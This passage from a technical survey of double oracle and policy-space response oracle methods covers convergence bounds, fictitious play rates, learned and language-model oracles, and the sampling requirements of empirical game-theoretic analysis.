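They also wanted a slow example among game trees, in which exactly one sequence of moves leads to each position. In their zero-sum example, chance picks one of k rooms, and both players see which one and choose 0 or 1. In the first room, player 1 wins if the choices match, so both players should randomise. In every other room, player 1 loses only by choosing 0 when player 2 chooses 1, so player 1 should choose 1. The equilibrium needs only two strategies for each player.

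A pure strategy is a list of k digits, one per room. Player 1 starts with all ones and player 2 with all zeros. Against all ones, any list that begins with 0 is a best response for player 2, including the one player 2 is already using. If player 2's oracle keeps returning a new best response anyway, and player 2 always switches to the newest list in the restricted equilibrium, then player 1's oracle keeps returning the list player 2 has just used. This can go on for at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, during which player 1 could always gain 2/k.

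Most of player 2's additions in this example are worthless. A natural repair is to add a response only if it gains at least some minimum amount α over the current payoff, which Zhang and Sandholm call α-double oracle. It breaks the rooms example for every α above zero, since player 2's new lists gain nothing. It does not help with the others:

| Game | Smallest equilibrium support per player | Choices that must go badly | Does a minimum gain help? |
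|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-the-string | 2ᵏ | none | no |
| Bigger number | 1 | none (random start) | no |
| Bigger number without the bonus | 1 | tied best responses (random start) | no |
| Incrementing game (tree, not zero-sum) | 1 | start, restricted equilibria | no |
| Rooms (tree, zero-sum) | 2 | start, restricted equilibria, tied best responses | yes |

In both bigger-number games, each added strategy gains the full amount available, so no useful threshold would block it. The incrementing game involves a similar climb, where a player exactly one ahead gains less than the other loses, and any larger difference hurts both.

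Breaking one example does not prove that α-double oracle is fast on game trees. Zhang and Sandholm leave that question open, along with whether plain double oracle can take exponentially long on a tree without bad luck in all of these choices. Some modified algorithms have better guarantees. For example, *XDO* (2021) describes one for trees that stops within as many rounds as there are situations the players can tell apart.

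### A limit on every method that uses best responses

Other algorithms that use best responses can also be slow in the worst case. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied algorithms that can look up the payoff of a pair of strategies or obtain a best response to a mixture, each in one unit of time. They proved that for every such algorithm there are games, with N strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, on which it needs at least about √N time to reliably get within ¼ of the value. They also gave an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium of any such game in about √N/ε² time, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

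A game with 40 binary decisions has about a trillion strategies (N). √N is only about a million, but it still grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Even an oracle that answers instantly cannot make all large games easy, so practical success must depend on properties of the particular games.

The bigger-number game shows where the square root can come from. Suppose both players in the 20-digit game start with the same 1,024 randomly drawn numbers instead of a single one. The highest is about 1,023 steps below the top on average, and double oracle can climb the remaining steps. The players end up with about 2,000 strategies each instead of a million. This works because the random draws supply strategies that no best response would have produced.

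### The speed of fictitious play

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games, but the rate guaranteed by analyzing her proof is very slow. If the players have m and n strategies, the gap after t steps is at most proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For a 10-by-10 game the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as many steps.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap actually shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/√t whatever the size of the game. Halving the gap would then take only four times as many steps. Rock-paper-scissors behaves this way. Starting from Rock, fictitious play chooses Rock once, Paper three times, Scissors five times, Rock seven times and so on. After 900 steps the gap is still 0.044, whereas double oracle finds the exact equilibrium of this game in its third round.

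Zhang and Sandholm described the question as open in 2024, but Wang (2025) has since shown that the conjecture is false. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* constructs a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first step. An earlier counterexample, found by Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan in 2014, relied on breaking ties between best responses in the worst way at every step. Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch and then moves to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so each stretch behaves as if fictitious play had just restarted.

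Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, found a way to repeat this kind of slowdown. Their method takes a game with rate t^(−1/k) and adds 2k + 3 strategies to produce one with rate t^(−1/(k+1)). A computer has checked the proof in the proof language Lean. The games are not especially large:

| Strategies per player | Rate | Extra steps needed to halve the gap |
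|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 31 | t^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

Again there are no ties after the first step, so no tie-breaking rule can help. Since k can be any whole number above 1, no single power of t describes the speed of fictitious play in all zero-sum games.

Karlin's rate does hold for some classes of games, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists two: games whose payoff matrix is zero off the diagonal, and a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. Both proofs make an assumption about how the players break ties, and the second also assumes that the players start alike. The paper also notes that an idealised, continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at rate 1/T, so much of the slowness comes from moving in discrete steps. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which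 games in general have Karlin's rate, and how bad the worst case is for a given number of strategies.

Double oracle has the stronger guarantee for a game of modest size. In the 76-strategy game it must stop at an exact equilibrium after at most 150 additions, though it has to solve a restricted game each round. When a game has trillions of strategies, neither algorithm's guarantee is useful in practice.

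### Infinitely many strategies

The argument that double oracle must stop fails if a strategy is a real number, such as a price or an angle. For example, the bigger-number game has no equilibrium if the numbers have no upper limit, because for any mixture there is a number high enough to beat it almost every time. Double oracle would keep adding higher numbers forever.

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* rules this out by assuming a continuous payoff function and compact strategy sets, such as closed intervals. In a compact set, some of any infinitely many best responses must be arbitrarily close to each other. Eventually a new response is so close to an old one that, by continuity, it gains almost nothing, so the gap tends to zero and eventually falls below the chosen tolerance.

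One of the paper's test games shows the process clearly. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1, and player 1 receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y. In equilibrium player 1 always chooses 0.2, player 2 chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, and the value is −0.48. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the algorithm proceeds like this:

| Round | x values in player 1's mixture | Probability that y = 1 | U | L | Gap |
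|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | −1 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 | −5.375 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.419 | −0.7 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0, 0.375 | 0.775 | −0.480 | −0.55 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.1875, 0.375 | 0.8125 | −0.467 | −0.484 | 0.018 |

The gap rises sharply in round 2, when player 1 plays only 0.75 and player 2 has an excellent reply that is not yet in the set. From round 3 onwards, player 1's best response is the midpoint of the two x values in the current mixture, so the algorithm approaches 0.2 by repeated halving. It never reaches 0.2 exactly, because no number of halvings of 0.75 produces it, so with a tolerance of zero it would run forever. But the gap falls to a quarter of its size each round and is below 0.001 by round 8.

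With zero tolerance, the mixtures may never converge. The paper constructs a game in which player 1 has two identical copies of each strategy, and the algorithm can alternate between the copies indefinitely. The theorem does guarantee that some subsequence of the mixtures converges, and that the limit of any convergent subsequence is an equilibrium. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the method beyond two-player zero-sum games.

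These results do not establish how many rounds the algorithm needs to reach a given tolerance. In the paper's experiments, the speed of convergence depended heavily on the starting strategies. One test used a version of Colonel Blotto in which two players divide their armies among battlefields and need a certain margin to win each one outright. With three battlefields, the algorithm converged much faster when it started from the three strategies that put a whole army on one battlefield than when it started from a random division. The best response to any division shifts troops by exactly the winning margin, so when the algorithm started from those three strategies, every later one fell on a regular grid that contained a solution.

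Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, bound the total number of calls to a best-response oracle for a variant in which the players take turns. One player looks for new strategies that shift the value of the restricted game by a set amount in that player's favour, then the other does the same, and the algorithm stops when neither can. Each turn takes many oracle calls. The bound depends on the tolerance and on measures of the game's complexity, but not on the number of strategies, so it can apply even when that number is infinite.

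One of these measures is the length of the longest staircase in the payoffs. A staircase of length m consists of strategies x₁ to xₘ for one player and y₁ to yₘ for the other, such that xⱼ does well against yᵢ when i is at most j, and worse by a fixed margin when i is greater than j. The bound grows exponentially with m. The payoffs of the bigger-number game are almost entirely a staircase, because each number beats every smaller number and no larger one. With k digits, the staircase has 2ᵏ − 1 steps.

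## Best-response oracles, from exact planners to language models

Bounds on the speed of double oracle are given in rounds or oracle calls, regardless of how long each call takes. A call can be a shortest-path search that finishes in a fraction of a second or a training run that plays tens of thousands of games. Even when the oracle was Dijkstra's algorithm, which is fast, it took up most of the running time in McMahan's experiments.

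Double oracle adds each strategy an oracle returns to the set and uses that strategy's payoff to decide whether to stop. A strategy is worth adding if it beats the current mixture, but stopping is justified only if no strategy in the full game does. An exact oracle can show whether one does because it returns a true best response. A weaker oracle may guarantee a payoff within some ε of the best, but most oracles based on machine learning offer neither guarantee.

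### Exact oracles

The simplest exact oracle checks every strategy, as McMahan's did for sensor placements. This is practical even for the games in *CAP-DO*, which have up to 9,880 strategies per player. Larger games need a method that rules out most strategies without checking them, as shortest-path search does.

Integer programming, which is linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers, does this for many security games. Manish Jain and colleagues applied double oracle to such games on graphs in 2011. Suppose a defender can put checkpoints on k roads, and the attacker's current mixture uses route p with probability qₚ to reach a target worth tₚ. The defender's best response solves

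maximise Σₚ qₚ tₚ zₚ subject to zₚ ≤ Σ xₑ over the roads e on route p, and Σₑ xₑ ≤ k,

where xₑ is 1 if road e has a checkpoint, zₚ is 1 if a checkpoint blocks route p, and both are otherwise 0. A solver can prove that its answer is optimal, though in the worst case the time it needs grows exponentially. The program lists only the routes in the attacker's current mixture, so it can stay small in a city with an astronomical number of routes.

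### Turning a game into a problem for one player

Games with many moves need a different reduction, which Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) describe in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*. With the opponents' mixture fixed, each opponent move has a known probability in every state of the game. Averaging over those moves gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that player i's action a in state s leads to state s′, and the average reward r(s, a). The opponents become part of the environment, which leaves a Markov decision process, a single-agent problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

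Value iteration solves it by repeating one update for every state and action:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ < 1. The estimates converge to the true values, and choosing the highest-valued action in each state is a best response. The method needs the exact probabilities and a table entry for every state and action, so as an exact oracle it suits only small games.

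The state has to include everything the player has observed so far. Suppose the opponent's mixture puts equal weight on a bold strategy that bets on 90% of hands and a timid one that bets on 30%, and the opponent draws one of them for a whole poker match. The chance of a bet on the first hand is 60%. If the opponent bets, the probability that it drew the bold strategy rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a bet on the second hand also rises to 75%. A best response therefore has to take earlier hands into account.

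Fixing the opponents also helps programs that learn by trial and error. When all the players learn at once, each one's environment changes as the others improve, so earlier experience becomes outdated. During an oracle call the opponents' mixture does not change, so the learner has a stationary problem and can use ordinary single-agent methods.

### Oracles that learn

According to Wellman and colleagues, Steve Phelps and colleagues were the first to generate strategies automatically in empirical game-theoretic analysis, in 2006. They used genetic search, which keeps the better candidates in a population and varies them to produce new ones, to set the parameters of a bidding strategy for the continuous double auction. They scored each candidate by how well it performed against the equilibrium of the current empirical game. Such a search can find only strategies that the chosen parameters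 can express. In 2010, the group extended the method to repeated rounds and tried scoring each strategy by the share of starting populations from which an evolutionary process would lead to it.

Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning in the same kind of market in 2009. Their program learned Q-values from simulated trading, so it did not need the probabilities that value iteration requires. In their surveys, Bighashdel and colleagues call the method tabular, but Wellman and colleagues describe the Q-functions as tile-coded. Tile coding covers a continuous quantity, such as a price, with several overlapping grids and estimates a value by adding one stored number from each, so experience at one price also changes the estimate for nearby prices. Both groups treat the study as an early case of double oracle with a learned oracle.

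Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind built it into a general procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a strategy. In each training game, the program draws the opponents' strategies from the current mixture, plays against them and adjusts the new network. After many games, it adds the network to the player's strategy set and simulates the missing payoffs. PSRO with equilibrium mixtures is double oracle with learned responses and estimated payoffs, but it also allows other rules for choosing the mixture.

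### What an inexact oracle does to the guarantee

If an oracle's response is not a best response, the measured gain from deviating is smaller than the true gain, so measured regret is only a lower bound on true regret. In the double oracle algorithm, the computed upper bound U can be too low and the lower bound L too high, so the value of the game may not lie between them.

In the earlier example where both players choose rock half of the time, the true exploitability is ½. If both searches find only scissors, which earns −¼, the measured exploitability is −½. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that their measure can be negative in this way. A negative value means the search failed to match even the current mixtures.

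In a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, neither player's search finds a better response. Such an equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium of the full game if both searches always return a response within ε of the best. Without a known ε, it may be far from an equilibrium of the full game.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested this idea on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to tell it from real data. Their version treats the two as players in a zero-sum game and uses Nash memory to build a mixture of networks for each. On a task with nine clusters of data points, they trained new networks to attack the finished solutions. Even small attackers could exploit an ordinary pair of networks, while the mixtures had near-zero measured exploitability against the largest attackers. This is good evidence that the mixtures are more robust, but the near-zero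 result applies only to attackers of the sizes they tried.

The process can still converge with an unreliable oracle. The PSRO survey states that, in finite games, the search must always have a non-zero probability of finding a profitable deviation when one exists. The deviation does not need to be a best response, because any profitable deviation is a new strategy, so the earlier argument that the sets cannot grow forever still holds.

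The stopping rule has to change, however, because one failed search is weak evidence that no improvement exists. If each search has a 10% chance of finding an existing improvement, it takes 44 independent failures in a row before the chance of missing it falls below 1%. In practice, the success rate is unknown. Oliehoek and colleagues start their networks from random settings, discard failed responses, and continue for a fixed number of rounds. Repeating the search does not help if it can never reach the missing strategy.

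An inexact oracle can be faster than an exact one. In the bigger-number game, an oracle that returned a random winning number would skip most of the steps that an exact oracle takes. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proves that in a symmetric zero-sum game, if the strategy set lacks part of the support of a full-game equilibrium, at least one of the missing strategies does not lose to the current restricted equilibrium. The exact best response is usually some other strategy, so an oracle that only has to avoid losing might find a useful strategy that an exact oracle would miss, though the theorem does not establish how likely that is.

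### Cutting the cost of training

PSRO trains a new network for each player in every round, and a network that starts from scratch has to relearn basic skills. One remedy is to start on later rounds before the current one finishes. Lanctot and colleagues tried this in 2017 with a fixed hierarchy of learners, each training against the equilibrium of those below it. They had to choose the number of learners in advance, and the lower learners kept changing after they had stopped improving, which destabilized training for those above.

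Pipeline PSRO avoids both problems by freezing each strategy when it finishes training. Suppose the set has ten finished strategies and there are three workers. The first worker trains the eleventh strategy against the equilibrium of those ten. The second trains the twelfth against the equilibrium of the ten and the unfinished eleventh, and the third trains the thirteenth against the equilibrium of all twelve. When the eleventh strategy stops improving, it joins the finished set. The twelfth then continues training against a fixed target, while the free worker starts the fourteenth.

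Only the lowest strategy in training can join the finished set, and it completes its training against finished strategies. With exact responses, the procedure is therefore equivalent to double oracle and has the same guarantee. The workers training higher strategies gain only a head start. Because their opponents keep changing, McAleer and colleagues expect three workers to be less than three times as fast as one. A neural network can pass the test of no longer improving without having reached a best response.

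The Pipeline PSRO paper tested the method on Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. With three workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version in which every worker trains against the same mixture. The paper defines exploitability as half the sum of the players' regrets, so the full sum is 0.8. The fixed hierarchy never reached a low exploitability.

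They also trained a program for Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play. After 820,000 games, it won an average of 71% of its matches against the four existing programs, and at least 65% against each. Those programs could not beat even intermediate human players, so the result is better evidence that the method scales than that the strategy is strong. They could estimate exploitability only from how well each new response did, which again gives a lower bound.

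Another way to avoid relearning is to store every strategy in one neural network, as NeuPL (2022) does. Each new strategy can then use skills learned for earlier ones, which speeds up adaptation to a new mixture, according to the PSRO survey. A later version trains against randomly drawn mixtures of the existing strategies, so that the network has an approximate response to any such mixture. How much training either version saves depends on how similar the responses are.

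To reuse knowledge, the Mixed-Oracle method of Max Smith and colleagues (2023) learns a response to each opponent strategy separately, then averages the Q-values, weighting each set by that strategy's probability in the mixture. This is exact in a one-move game, because the payoff against a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs against its strategies. With several moves it is an approximation, because each set of Q-values is computed as if the player will know from then on which opponent it faces.

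### Sharing experience between players

Standard PSRO runs separate training games for each player's response. Bighashdel and colleagues (2026) propose Joint Experience Best Response, which runs one set of games with every player using the current mixture, then computes all the responses from the recorded data. This halves the number of training games with two players and would cut it by 90% with ten.

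The records may lack the data needed to find a best response. In the second round of the four-strategy game described earlier, both players always choose Paper, so their records contain only Paper against Paper and don't show that Scissors would win. An ordinary oracle would discover this by trying Scissors. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed records, generally has this weakness.

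The paper tries several remedies. One keeps the current mixture's behaviour wherever there is little data, which is safe but limits improvement. Another has each player depart from its mixture with probability δ during data collection, playing either a random move or one from the response it is currently learning. A hybrid trains the responses separately about every tenth round.

The basic version stayed close to standard PSRO in Kuhn poker, which is tiny, but stalled at a higher exploitability in the larger Leduc poker. Departures towards the new response worked best, at δ = 0.5, and came close to standard PSRO with one million training games over 100 rounds instead of two million. The hybrid matched PSRO with about 1.1 million. Random departures helped less and did harm above δ = 0.4.

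For two-player zero-sum games, the researchers prove that if each response is within ε of the best against the altered mixture, the final profile is an (ε + 2Rδ)-equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the bound is ε + R, which guarantees nothing because no player can gain more than R by deviating. The evidence for that setting is therefore experimental. In three simulated games with continuous movement, it did about as well as standard PSRO, but the experiments used three random seeds and measured exploitability with learned responses.

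### Learned starting points with an exact check

Learning can also speed up double oracle without weakening its guarantee. The guarantee holds for any starting set of strategies, so a learned model can propose that set and an exact oracle can check the result. *CAP-DO* does this for families of related games, such as those an inspection agency faces when costs and threats change each week but its possible plans stay the same.

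In the test games, a defender inspects three targets and an attacker attacks three, out of 16, 30 or 40. The method first solves a batch of training games and labels the strategies that double oracle added or that appeared in the final equilibrium. It then trains one model per player to rank strategies by how likely they are to be useful, given the current costs and target values. For a new game, ordinary double oracle starts from the 50 highest-ranked strategies for each player. It accepts a solution only if U − L, divided by the scale of the payoffs, is at most 0.05.

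With 30 targets and at most three rounds of additions, the learned method certified 88% of new games. The figure was 74% when starting from 50 strategies chosen by a hand-written rule, and 0.7% for double oracle from its usual small start. The hand-written rule is the fairer comparison, since the usual start has far fewer strategies. With ten rounds allowed, the learned method certified every game and made an average of 4.2 oracle calls, compared with 6.7 for the hand-written rule.

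The method is worthwhile only if it saves more time on new games than preparation takes. For the 40-target games, solving the training batch took 286 seconds and fitting the better ranking model took 13, while proposing strategies for a new game took about 0.12 seconds. The preparation makes sense for an agency that solves such games every week but probably not for a single game.

Skipping the exact check risks accepting wrong solutions. In tests with 16 targets that checked only the attacker's possible gains, 36% of the solutions were wrongly accepted with a simple ranking model and 9% with a better one. The worst errors were on the defender's side, which had not been checked.

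### Language models that write strategies

A large language model can also serve as an oracle by writing a strategy as a computer program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces PSRO's reinforcement learning with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round, the system solves the empirical game and gives the model the rules, the required program format and the opponent strategies in the equilibrium mixture, as source code or plain-language summaries. The model writes a Python function that maps a player's observations to an action, and the system adds the function to the strategy set.

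They compared three ways of using the model. The simplest asks for one program and accepts it. Refinement tests the program against the current mixture and, if it loses on average, asks for up to ten revisions. The most computationally intensive uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly modify many programs and uses their scores to choose which to develop further.

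None of these guarantees a best response. Refinement stops as soon as the program does not lose, and in a symmetric zero-sum game every strategy in the equilibrium's support breaks even against the mixture, so a copy of one would pass the test.

The first test game was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws. Choosing at random every time is an equilibrium, so the challenge is to exploit weaker opponents without becoming predictable. The researchers ran each version for 20 rounds and then played its final mixture against 43 programs from past competitions:

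| Method | Average return | Worst loss to one program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Refinement, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Single attempt, with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Single attempt, no opponent information | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Language model choosing each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
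| Regret minimisation, trained by self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

Information about the opponents mattered most. Without it, the programs did well on average but lost heavily to at least one opponent. AlphaEvolve, the strongest search, had the lowest worst-case loss of the code-writing versions, though this loss varied widely between runs (25.2 ± 20.3). It also had the lowest return, because it optimises against an equilibrium mixture that gives weak strategies little or no weight.

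All the code-writing versions in the table except the one without opponent information clearly beat PSRO with deep reinforcement learning. That was a weak baseline, since a program that plays at random would break even. Regret minimisation had a better combined score than any of the code-writing versions. So did a language model that predicts the opponent's next throw, but it scored only slightly better than refinement and needs 1,000 model calls per match. Refinement needs at most 220 calls for the entire run, and the finished programs need none.

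The second game was Leduc poker over 100 hands. The opponents were a near-equilibrium strategy, computed with an algorithm called CFR+, and two simple programs that always call or almost always fold:

| Method | Average return | Worst loss to one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Single attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |
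| Near-equilibrium strategy | 39.8 | 0.0 |

Here a stronger oracle did better on both measures. AlphaEvolve's mixture won an average of 110.3 from the opponent that always calls, compared with 62.1 for the near-equilibrium strategy, which does not adapt. The mixture's loss of 4.4 to the near-equilibrium opponent may understate its exploitability, because that opponent is not designed to exploit weaknesses, and one built to attack the mixture could win more.

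### What readable code adds and risks

People can inspect a program in a way they cannot inspect a neural network. The best Leduc program estimates how often the opponent folds and how likely its own hand is to win, and then calculates the value of a raise:

value of raising = P(fold) × pot + (1 − P(fold)) × expected result if the opponent calls.

This explains how the program plays against both simple opponents. When the opponent always calls, P(fold) is close to 0, so the program stops bluffing and raises only with strong hands. When the opponent almost always folds, the value is close to the whole pot whatever cards the program holds, so it bluffs constantly.

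A readable program can still be complex. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 predictors, weights each by the fifth power of its recent score, and models how the opponent might be predicting it. A person can check each part but would struggle to work out in advance what the whole program will do. Comments in the code describe the intended strategy, which may differ from what the code does. The language model sometimes writes programs that do not run, so the system has to detect errors and ask the model to try again.

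Hennes and colleagues accept that the model's training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors. They answer that each response had to suit a new mixture of programs, which the model could not have memorised. This is a fair point about the loop, but the test opponents came from old public competitions, and the model's familiarity with them could still raise the scores. It is also unclear whether the method can work for games such as Stratego or StarCraft, where a description of the state and the opponents may not fit in a prompt.

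### Solvers against problem generators

Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO) applies the same loop to problems that do not look like games. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from methods in which a language model writes and improves a heuristic, a fast rule for finding good but not necessarily optimal solutions. These methods usually score each heuristic on a fixed set of problems, so it can become specialised to that set.

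ASRO adds a second player, whose strategies are programs that generate problems for the first player's programs to solve. The generator's payoff is the average percentage by which the solver's result exceeds a reference solution. If the reference packs some items into 20 bins and the solver uses 22, the excess is 10%. The generator gains nothing from a problem that is hard for every method unless the solver does worse than the reference, so it cannot win just by making problems large.

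Each round computes the payoffs of all solver-generator pairs, finds an equilibrium and searches for a new solver and a new generator. The search uses an existing method, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves a population of programs written by a language model, here DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline was EoH alone, trained on a fixed source of problems, so the two systems differ mainly in where their training problems come from.

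The researchers ran eight rounds on three tasks. In bin packing, items arrive one at a time and the solver must place each at once. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, and vehicle routing asks for the cheapest delivery routes for vehicles with limited capacity. These are the average excesses over the reference on some of the test sets:

| Test set | EoH | ASRO |
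|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, same type as EoH's training problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, hard set with items in ascending size | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Travelling salesman, random cities | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Travelling salesman, standard problems with over 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, set A | 20.19% | 16.85% |
| Vehicle routing, set F | 59.78% | 28.71% |

In bin packing, one opposing generator produced sequences that seemed easy at first but left many bins with small, useless gaps. The equilibrium gave this generator most of the weight, and the next solver avoided leaving such gaps even when an item fitted well.

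More varied training problems explain part of the improvement. EoH also did better when Ke and colleagues trained it on a mixture of problem types, or against a generator with each side keeping only its latest program. Both versions still did worse than ASRO, especially on the larger travelling salesman problems, which supports keeping the old strategies. ASRO also did better when both systems had the same amount of time.

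These programs are still not competitive with specialised solvers. Their 28.71% excess in vehicle routing is large, partly because they only control a simple rule for choosing the next customer. On several travelling salesman problems, ASRO's tours came out slightly shorter than the published best. The published tours are proven optimal, so this is probably because the two calculations round distances differently.

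Accurate payoffs also depend on good reference solutions, which are hard to find for some of the problems. If the reference is poor, the solver's measured excess is too small, and so is the generator's payoff for finding a weakness. The researchers list this noise as a limitation. They measured convergence with responses from the same kind of language-model search, so a small measured gain shows only that this search found little to improve.

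## Errors in the estimated payoffs

Even with perfect oracles, the double oracle loop can go wrong if the estimated payoffs are inaccurate. Each payoff in an empirical game is an average over simulated plays, so it has some random error. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays.

In the three-bidder auction, a small sampling error could change the set of equilibria. When both rivals used a shading factor of 0.5, a factor of 0.3 earned only 0.1 more than 0.5 did. If the profit from one simulated run has a standard deviation of 20, each average over 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.2, which is twice the gap. If the average for 0.3 had been 0.2 lower, the empirical game would have had a second equilibrium, with all three bidders at 0.5.

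An equilibrium of the empirical game that is not an equilibrium of the restricted game is called spurious. Wellman and colleagues looked for spurious equilibria in 100 randomly generated auctions with three bidders, four goods and three shading factors. They tested all 27 pure profiles after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs of each, accepting a profile if its regret was within a tolerance that allowed for sampling error. After 100 runs, many of the accepted profiles were spurious, but the number of spurious profiles fell steadily with more runs. The tolerance also shrank with more runs, so the later tests were stricter.

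### From payoff errors to equilibrium errors

An empirical game with payoffs û is a uniform ε-approximation of the restricted game with payoffs u if no entry is off by more than ε:

|ûᵢ(s) − uᵢ(s)| ≤ ε for every player i and every pure profile s.

The error in a mixture's payoff is also at most ε, because it is a weighted average of errors that are each at most ε.

Suppose σ is an equilibrium of the restricted game. For any deviation s′ by player i,

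ûᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) + ε ≤ uᵢ(σ) + ε ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + 2ε.

The first and last steps each allow for one payoff error, and the middle step holds because σ is an equilibrium. So every equilibrium of the restricted game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game.

Now suppose σ is a 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game. The same argument in the other direction gives

uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ) + ε ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + 3ε ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 4ε,

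so σ is a 4ε-equilibrium of the restricted game. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, proved both halves. An analyst who collects all the 2ε-equilibria of the empirical game will miss no true equilibrium, and will include no profile with a regret above 4ε.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) showed that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, an exact equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most 2ε in the restricted game. A spurious equilibrium is therefore a near-equilibrium when the estimates are accurate. In the auction, if 0.5 for everyone were wrongly accepted as an equilibrium, a bidder would lose about 0.1 out of 36.9.

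### How many simulations this takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m independent samples, all within a range of width c, misses the true mean by more than ε. The chance is at most 2 · exp(−2mε²/c²). In a table of G payoffs, the chance that at least one misses is at most G times as large. Setting that total equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives the number of samples per entry:

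m ≥ c² · ln(2G/δ) / (2ε²).

Take payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%. A two-player zero-sum game with ten strategies per player has 100 entries, because one player's payoff determines the other's. The logarithm is ln(4,000) = 8.29, and dividing by 0.02 gives 415 samples per entry, or 41,500 in all. Larger strategy sets cost more:

| Strategies per player | Entries | Samples per entry | Total |
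|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 346 | 8,650 |
| 10 | 100 | 415 | 41,500 |
| 20 | 400 | 485 | 194,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 645 | 6,450,000 |

The number of samples needed per entry grows slowly, so nearly all of the extra sampling comes from the growing number of entries. When each player has k strategies, adding one more for each creates 2k + 1 new entries, so the eleventh pair of strategies adds 21 entries and the hundredth adds 199.

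The guarantee is also weak for the number of samples it requires. With ε at 0.1, the solution's regret could be as high as 0.2, a fifth of the payoff range. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, ε has to be 0.005, which takes 400 times as many samples, or about 16.6 million for ten strategies per player.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of players. Five players with ten strategies each have 100,000 profiles and 500,000 payoffs, and the formula requires 841 runs of each profile, or about 84 million runs. If the players are interchangeable, there are 2,002 profiles with 7,150 distinct payoffs, and the total falls to about 1.26 million. That is still far too many for some simulators. In the supply chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, one run took seven hours of processor time, so even 41,500 runs would take one processor 33 years.

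Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, distinguish the computation needed to run the simulator from the data it takes as input. An auction study that pays for market research on what bidders are willing to spend can use the same 415 sets of valuations for all 100 profiles, but it still has to run the simulator 41,500 times.

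### Spending simulations where they matter

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs, so it allows for the worst possible noise. Bennett's inequality also uses their variance. If v is the largest variance of any payoff, it is enough to take

m ≥ 2 ln(2G/δ) · (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

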